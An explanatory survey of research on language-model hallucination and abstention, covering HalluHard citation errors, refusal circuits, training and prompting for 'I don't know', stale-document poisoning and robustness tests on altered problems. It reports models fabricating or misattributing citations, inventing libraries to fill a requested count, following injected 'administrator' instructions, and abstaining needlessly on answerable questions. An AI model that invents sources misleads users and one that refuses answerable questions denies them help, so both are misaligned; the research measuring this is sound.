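People usually ask chatbots for explanations rather than a single date or number, then follow up on the answers, and they may want sources. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions ("seed questions"), with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come from an earlier study and from bar exams. Half of the research questions concern papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half concern papers with 5 to 30.

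After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A judging program then picks five claims at random from each answer and looks for the cited sources in up to five rounds of web searches. It can download whole documents, including PDFs, whereas an older, widely used checker had access only to search-engine snippets. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as cited or does not support what the model attributed to it. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists as cited, but its questions must have answers that do not change over time.

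Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole answer and marks it as hallucinated if it installs a package, imports a component or calls a function that does not exist. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the seed questions in each of the other three fields, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model and field. These are the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that they tested both with and without web search:

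| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Both models date from late 2025 and have successors. Rates were already falling then. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 averaged 71.8% and GPT-5.2, released four months later, averaged 58.8%. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better than those in the table.

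The rates are high partly because the standard is strict. In the legal questions, a citation with the right case but the wrong year fails, and so does a claim that its source supports only in part. A true statement with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims are false. The strict standard is right for a lawyer who has to file the citation, but someone who only wants to know the rule may not care about such errors.

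In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. In the research conversations, models repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from their first answers in later ones. The rate fell in programming, where Fan and colleagues noticed that users' requests tend to narrow from building something to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to make things up.

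In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to compare obscure things with things that do not exist. A question might be about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, or the gallery that represents Aisha K. Belmonte, an invented artist. The models abstained more readily on the invented items and made more errors on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while invented ones leave none. If so, a test that used only invented names would overstate how readily models abstain when they don't know the answer.

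### Why search sometimes fails to help

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter. But the rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Claude in programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, given the number of claims and answers sampled, so they show that search didn't help much in those two cases but not that it did harm.

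Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately for the research questions, which shows most clearly what search fixes. With search, the share of claims whose source did not exist as cited fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. The share whose source did not support the claim fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links their search returned. A model that cannot open a paper has the right title and perhaps a summary, and fills in the details itself.

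Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT-5.2-thinking, which cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this difference likely explains the gap between the two models. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing pages that are easier to read, though researchers may find an encyclopedia less useful as a citation than a paper.

None of this directly explains the results in law and programming, but search helped GPT-5.2-thinking in both fields. It halved the model's hallucination rate in programming, so the web does contain the information needed to avoid many of those errors, and Claude presumably did not look for it or did not use it well. In law, both models had hallucination rates of about a third with search. GPT-5.2-thinking may already have known most of what a search could have found, and the remaining errors may be misreadings or small citation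 errors that another search would not fix.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination either. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources at higher effort, which gave them more chances to make errors.

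### Hard questions and ordinary use

A model's hallucination rate depends on both the questions and the denominator, so very different figures for the same model need not conflict. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% even without web search, according to Fan and colleagues. GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on HalluHard. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for the same model.

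Test designers choose hard questions because questions that every model answers correctly can't be used to rank models. Removing the easy questions makes a test less like what people ordinarily ask. If 2% of a user's questions were as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, and a model answered 24% of these falsely and made no mistakes on the rest, the user would get a false answer about once in 200 questions. Nobody knows the real share of hard questions, and it must differ greatly between a patent lawyer and a pupil doing homework, so error rates in real use need to be measured separately.

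The wording of a question can also invite errors. One of HalluHard's programming prompts asks for five Scala libraries that perform a particular networking task, and a model that can name only three may make up two more to reach five. AA-Omniscience is limited in that its original questions were all in English and many came from British and American sources. Jackson and colleagues also warn that, because GPT-5 wrote the questions, the wording might favour models from the same family.

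Automated graders also make errors. Under the 2025 grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million. "1.5" is incorrect for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0, so a nearly right answer counts as a hallucination. Such cases may be rare, and Artificial Analysis has since changed its grading model. They matter most for a model with a very low hallucination rate, because grading errors can make up a larger share of its recorded false answers.

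Judging whether a document supports a claim is harder than comparing two numbers. HalluHard's judge agreed with two human annotators on whether a source existed for 97% of claims, but on whether the source supported the claim for only 88%. The annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions. If the judge's disagreements all ran in one direction, a measured rate could be off by 12 points, more than the eight-point gap between the two models with search. The comparison covered only ten answers, containing about 120 claims, all about research papers. The annotators needed around ten hours to check them because they had to read the papers first.

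## Experiments that change how often models guess

Models that know about the same amount differ greatly in how often they guess. To find out why, researchers change one thing, such as a component inside the model, the reward during training or the wording of the prompt, and count the answers before and after. A useful change makes the model withhold mainly wrong answers. Withholding half of all answers at random would halve the number of correct answers as well as the number of errors.

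### A default refusal and what overrides it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined by default to answer questions about unfamiliar things. "Known entity" circuits overrode this refusal when active. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up. When they added signals of familiarity to its internal state, it began to hallucinate.

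*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found a similar switch using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into a small number of recognisable features. One "known entity" feature became active for athletes the model knew. Strengthening it during a question about an invented athlete made a false answer more likely. Researchers could also steer the model the other way, making it refuse questions about people it knew.

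These results suggest why a model might guess even without outside interference. A name may be familiar enough to turn off the refusal even though the model has learned almost nothing else about the person. That would help explain why models made more errors on obscure items than on invented ones in HalluHard.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such interventions change the behaviour of ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

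Before a model writes the first token of its reply, it assigns a score to every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "Don't know". A positive margin means the top answer token scored higher. The sign of the margin matched whether the full reply gave an answer in 97.6% of cases. The share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

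Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that determines the final scores, so researchers can calculate how far each one moves the margin. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. The components whose gates resisted the pressure form the circuit, which makes up about 5% of all components in the median model. Those that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and often fail to cancel the earlier components' effect.

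Amplifying either group by a factor of up to three changed the models' decisions as follows, on average:

| | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the abstention components prevented about ten unsupported answers per hundred unanswerable questions, but also caused about ten needless abstentions per hundred answerable ones. Much stronger amplification of the answering components nearly eliminated needless abstention. But even when the abstention components were amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. Removing the answering components made the models answer more often on balance, not less, so the two groups are not simple opposites.

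Nguyen and colleagues got better results from reading the circuit than from amplifying it. They trained a small separate network on the contribution of each component. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The components evidently carry information about whether a question is answerable, some of which is lost when the model adds them up. The gain over the margin shrank to 6.9 points on two datasets not used in training. The experiment also covers only guesses at unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, such as a wrong birthday.

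### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two scoring rules. Both gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first rule also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the second gave 0.

The training method generates a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's score with the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every reply scores −1 under the first rule, so training favors none of them. Under the second rule, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. In groups that contained abstentions and at least one correct answer, abstention became rarer during training. The second rule could therefore teach the model to abstain on some questions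 without making it abstain on all of them.

These are average results on four sets of factual questions, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Correct, first rule | Wrong, first rule | Correct, second rule | Wrong, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval | 52.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.6 | 70.6 | 18.6 | 12.9 |
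| Qwen2.5-7B with retrieval | 47.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

Without retrieval, the second rule reduced Llama's wrong answers by 43 per hundred questions and its correct answers by about 6. Compared with Llama before any of this training, which got 32.1% right and 53.1% wrong, correct answers fell by only about one point. An older method trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions on which all of 256 sampled answers are wrong. It did worse than the second rule on both measures, with Llama getting 19.9% right and 33.5% wrong.

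The size of the reward for abstaining matters a great deal. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied it in two small models that answered four-option questions from medical entrance exams. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The results below are the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

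| Reward r | Chance needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When abstaining scored −0.5, even a random choice among four options would match it on average, so it is unsurprising that neither model abstained. Granite's collapse at the other end is also easy to explain. It was right on 46.8% of the questions before training, so answering all of them would average −0.06 points. Once abstaining scores more than that, a model that is poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones does better by never answering. Qwen was right on 67.5%, so answering everything would average 0.35 points, still more than the 0.3 for abstaining.

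However, Qwen's caution also reduced its correct answers. When Jha and colleagues added an "I don't know" option without any training, the model got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 removed about 17 wrong answers and 17 correct ones per hundred questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already shows occasionally. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training and on none afterward, even though its training used the −0.25 reward for abstaining. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Its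 wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

Terven and colleagues ran into a related problem in twelve training runs on Qwen3-14B. Their scoring rule subtracts the confidence threshold from the score of every attempted answer, and training compares each score with the average for its group of replies. If every reply in a group is an attempt, raising the threshold lowers all the scores equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The runs varied the group size and the use of the threshold but gave no consistent improvement. Even with the same recipe, different random seeds could produce opposite results.

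### Stating the stakes in the prompt

People who use a model through a company's service usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote one with three parts: a request for the model's confidence; a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"; and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the model's confidence is above 70%.

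On PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini gave about 45 correct and 52 wrong answers per hundred questions without the special prompt, and 36 correct and 20 wrong with it. Whenever the model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked for its best guess. Counting these guesses, the model had stated 81% of its correct answers the first time and withheld 64% of its wrong ones.

Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure made it abstain too often. GPT-5 mini's answers dropped to 23 correct and 6 wrong, and Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Asking for a confidence figure seems to help prevent this. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with the full prompt, but only 25% when that request was removed.

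Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme scoring rules. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model that maximised its score would answer only when at least 99.4% sure. But 42.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong, about the same as the 41.8% with a penalty of 1. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, abstaining always scored higher, yet the model still gave 68% of the correct answers it could produce. It evidently responded to a reward for abstaining, but it did not calculate which choice would score higher.

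Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that stated a confidence threshold and the matching score for abstention, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

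A model that followed the rule would never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Moon found such reversals on between 1% and 40% of questions, depending on the model. The models' uncertainty about their own knowledge cannot fully explain their failure to follow the rule. In another test, Moon told them how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (applying it exactly), they averaged 0.04.

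Larger models may be better at adjusting how often they answer to a stated confidence threshold. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% each would have scored higher by never answering. Training on stated thresholds gave mixed results in Moon's experiments. One version of OLMo 3 7B, trained on thresholds of 50% and 90%, answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

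Alternatively, ordinary software can apply the threshold to the model's self-assessment. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a realistic probability, and released only answers whose probability was above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this released 46% of the answers, of which 71% were correct. The "I abstain" line let through only 7%. But when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it to PopQA, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than never answering.

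*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested an external threshold on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. Each model listed the information it needed to answer a question and rated its confidence in each item. It answered only if the average rating was at least 0.9. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and every model improved. But the models withheld about 100 of the 817 answers, and 69% of these would have been correct. The procedure also takes three rounds with the model instead of one.

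### Checking whether repeated answers agree

A confidence figure in words is only one sign of uncertainty. A model that is guessing may also give different answers when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon, France" count as one answer.
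3. Calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model is asked ten times where an obscure painter was born, and five answers mean Lyon, three Marseille and two Lille. The entropy is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.5 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers meant Lyon, and 3.3 bits if each meant a different town. Without grouping the answers by meaning first, ten wordings of a correct answer would look as uncertain as ten different towns. A system can withhold answers whose entropy is above a set limit.

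The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. As Terven and colleagues point out, any check based on agreement can miss a consistent error. If the model has learned a common misconception, such as a wrong birthplace that many web pages repeat, all ten samples may give Lyon and the entropy is zero, even though the painter came from Nice. More samples would only repeat the mistake, and ten answers take roughly ten times the computation of one.

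Later detectors often use information from inside the model. Nguyen and colleagues compared several detectors by how often each ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. Random guessing would score 50%. Across their ten models, semantic entropy averaged about 53%, HaMI, which reads a model's internal activations, averaged 84%, and the network that reads the commit-abstain circuit averaged 86%. The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage because a model can give the same baseless reply to an unanswerable question every time. Still, it shows that the choice of detector should depend on the kind of error.

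Another approach is to train a second model to grade the first one's answers. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B produce 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions and trained a copy of it, which they call a selector, to predict which were correct. The selector judges an answer's content rather than its consistency, so it could in principle learn to catch errors that the first model repeats. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, it released 30.9% of answers on average, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter based on the original model's self-assessment released 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

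On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector released only 9.5% of answers, and 43% of those were marked wrong. It still scored better than the filter, but worse than never answering. The automatic grader required an exact match with a reference answer, so it marked some correct answers wrong. A human reviewer partially corrected the grading, but the results still did not show that the selector was better than never answering.

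### Retrieval and outdated documents

When a model abstains, it avoids giving a false answer, but the user still lacks the correct one, which retrieval can supply. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, retrieval raised the share of correct answers by 13 to 19 percentage points for both models under both scoring rules. Its effect on errors was less consistent. In Llama before the extra training, retrieval raised correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model abstained less often when given documents.

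A document may also be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which an official source reversed earlier guidance. In one case, the US Supreme Court in 2024 ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. A 2020 legal guide that describes the doctrine is genuine and was correct when published.

Ahmed and colleagues first asked each question without any document and kept those that the model answered correctly. They then asked again with one outdated document. Without a document, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field. Outdated documents overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 on the policies of online platforms. The rates outside medicine are rough because the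 samples are smaller.

The prompt strongly affects these results. The paper's main comparisons use an instruction to follow the document if it conflicts with prior knowledge, and the GPT-5.5 figures probably do too. Ahmed and colleagues tested two smaller models on medical questions with and without this instruction. It raised the share of overturned answers from 37% to 75% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 66% in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who wants summaries to be faithful to their sources has good reason to give such an instruction, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat a source's errors.

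The same deference is useful when the document is current. When six open models received the instruction and up-to-date medical documents for questions they had failed to answer correctly on their own, they gave the right answer at least 97% of the time. A model that resisted documents in general would therefore lose much of the benefit of retrieval.

The models need a way to recognise when guidance no longer applies. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. Llama-3.1-70B switched from the old answer to the new one in 7 of the 50 cases, and Qwen2.5-72B in 6. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, they switched in 47 and 50 cases respectively. The first version was a hard test because a date alone does not show that an authority has changed its guidance, and a person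 who had not heard about the change would also fail.

Better search can remove some outdated pages before the model receives them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents partly by how recent they were, which reduced overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. For GPT-4o in medicine, the rate fell from 62.1% to 52.9%. When the dates were wrong, the system never selected the current document. Publishers who mark old guidance as withdrawn, with the date, may therefore improve accuracy more than a better ranking formula would.

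### The price of fewer guesses

The experiments on training and prompting used different models and questions, but dividing the number of errors each change avoided by the number of correct answers it lost gives a rough comparison. The last column gives the same ratio for withholding answers at random. That ratio depends only on how often the model was wrong before the change.

| Change | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Correct answers lost per 100 questions | Avoided per correct answer lost | Random withholding |
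|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for abstaining in training, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Prompt with confidence, scores and principles, GPT-5 mini | 31.7 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Reward of 0.3 for abstaining in training, Qwen-3-4B | 17.0 | 17.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Confidence in each item of information, eleven models | 4.2 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

All four changes did two to four times better than random withholding, so the models have some usable information about which of their answers are wrong. But the higher the starting accuracy, the more correct answers are lost for each error avoided. Llama was wrong on most questions, so there were many errors to remove. The eleven models in the last row were already right 87% of the time, and they lost about two correct answers for each error they avoided. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a correct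 one does good, which may be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a trivia question.

Developers can reduce guessing almost as far as they like, as Granite's 100% abstention shows. Keeping the correct answers requires telling right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Selectors and calibrated thresholds can do this, but they must be fitted on questions with known answers, preferably from the field in which people will use the model. They have failed on one set of trivia questions after being fitted on another.

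## Controlled tests with altered and unfamiliar problems

Abstention and retrieval help when a model lacks a fact, but a model can also fail when the question contains everything it needs. To test whether unfamiliarity causes such failures, researchers take problems that a model solves, change something that should not matter, and compare its scores on the original and altered versions. A model that has learned a general method should do equally well on both.

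A model can score lower on the altered problem for several reasons. It may have memorised the original, or a routine that works only for problems of the usual form. It may use the right method but make a mistake partway through, or reach its output limit before finishing the answer. The test may also be faulty, for instance if the change made the problem harder or impossible.

These explanations predict different results. If memorisation is the cause, unfamiliar names or rules should lower scores even on short problems. If the model loses track of earlier steps or reaches its output limit, scores should fall as solutions get longer, and letting the model write a program should help. If the change made the problem harder, people should also do worse on it, but few of these experiments test people.

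### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates with changeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. The resulting 50 tests needed the same reasoning, but models' scores varied from one to the next. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical new version, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, the difference was negligible.

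A second experiment added a remark that had no bearing on the answer. One altered problem runs roughly as follows:

> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, the largest drop, and substantially even for o1-preview, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark about size helped some but not others.

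Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. That would explain the subtraction, but school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so some pupils might also try to use the five.

Newer models handle most of these changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests. The stronger models, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both from 2025), handled rewording, misspellings and odd formatting well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences, but the older GPT-4o mini did not.

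In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 model configurations on GSM-Symbolic. They also wrote new stories around the original numbers, so a story about a spreading plague might become one about a spreading rumour. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original GSM8K problems. Both GPT models are from 2025 and ran at medium reasoning effort.

| Change | Average of 14 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
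|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| New names and numbers | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| New story | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| New names, numbers and story | 8.3 | 7.6 | 11.8 |

GPT-5.1 lost more than its predecessor in every row, so newer models are not always more robust. The losses in the last two rows probably overstate brittleness. Singh and colleagues tested the rewritten problems on three older models and, to remove easy ones, discarded many on which all three agreed. Some rewrites also add a step. In one version a shopper with $1,100 has $11 left, and in another she has 1% left. Both versions have the same answer, but the second requires calculating a percentage.

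Memorisation probably explains part of the loss. Singh and colleagues found some faulty rewrites that changed the numbers in a problem, but models still gave the original answer. When they rewrote other kinds of test, accuracy fell by about 5% on a test from 2022 but did not fall on one from November 2025, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

In computer security, *Reveree* (2026) reran reverse-engineering challenges that models had already solved, after changing the challenges' names or descriptions. On one set, picoCTF, models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 lost at most 5 points. Some of that loss may be due to chance, because scores that start at 100% can only fall. A small average loss can still include large drops on particular problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of competition problems where an edit sharply reduced a model's accuracy,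 but selected examples can't show how common such failures are.

### False premises and corrupted data

Two changes to the problems sharply lowered the accuracy of all four models Golsefid tested. One was an added instruction that conflicted with the problem, such as a hint to use the wrong operation or a supposed command from an administrator. This cut every model's accuracy to below 80% of its normal level. It partly tests whose instructions a model follows, so it is a less direct measure of mathematical ability.

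The models usually noticed when a question left out essential information or cited made-up evidence, but they tended to calculate an answer anyway when the premise was impossible.

Later models have a similar weakness in longer tasks. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, as scientific agents. When the researchers corrupted the data or statistical evidence, the models kept working but more often reached wrong conclusions. Their accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, while their progress through the task fell by less than 4. GPT-5.6 was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on normal tasks (96.4% against 94.8%), but its accuracy fell further, by 31 points, when a task had an invalid premise.

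These losses show that a good score on well-formed problems does not reliably predict whether a model will notice a badly formed one. They do not count as brittleness in the strict sense, because corrupted data would mislead many human scientists too.

### Familiar tasks under different rules

Changing the rules of a task also makes a memorised answer useless. In base 8, the digits run from 0 to 7 and the second column counts eights instead of tens. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gives the base-8 example 14 + 57 = 73. In the right-hand column, 4 + 7 is eleven, which is one eight and three ones, so you write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 1 + 5 + 1 = 7. A model that defaults to base 10 will answer 71.

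In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues built 11 such "counterfactual" tasks, including arithmetic in other bases, a version of the Python programming language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check whether the model had understood the new rule.

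GPT-4, then the leading model, did consistently and substantially worse under the new rules. But the models tested still beat random guessing on most of the tasks. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on routines tied to the usual conditions.

Models did badly on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, and some researchers took this as evidence that the models could not reason by analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) instead attributes the failures to difficulty with counting. To find the letter two places after a given letter in a shuffled list, a model has to keep track of positions. When the model could write code, it often did so for this task.

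In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by changing facts instead of rules. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The logic stayed intact. For example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. Each passage came with 12 questions, most of which the model could answer from the text alone.

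Claude Sonnet 4.6, a February 2026 model since superseded, answered 95.7% of questions correctly with real names and 92.3% with invented ones. This small drop in accuracy raised the error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%. A model reciting from memory would often give the real-world answer to a question about the invented passage, but only about 2% of Claude's errors on the reasoning questions were of this kind. Familiar content evidently helps models in some way other than supplying the answer.

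More reasoning did not remove the gap. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high. Invented names might slow human readers down too, but Tighidet and colleagues tested only models.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most disputed experiment of this kind, reported in Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles at different sizes while keeping the rules the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

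"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on puzzles of different sizes, with and without reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to nearly zero either way. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks.

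Two other results seemed harder to explain. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, with most of their token allowance left. Including a step-by-step solution method in the prompt also made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

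### Objections to the puzzle experiment

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the collapse on the design of the experiment. One objection was that the answers became too long. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but the solution for 13 takes 82,000. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to avoid a long answer.

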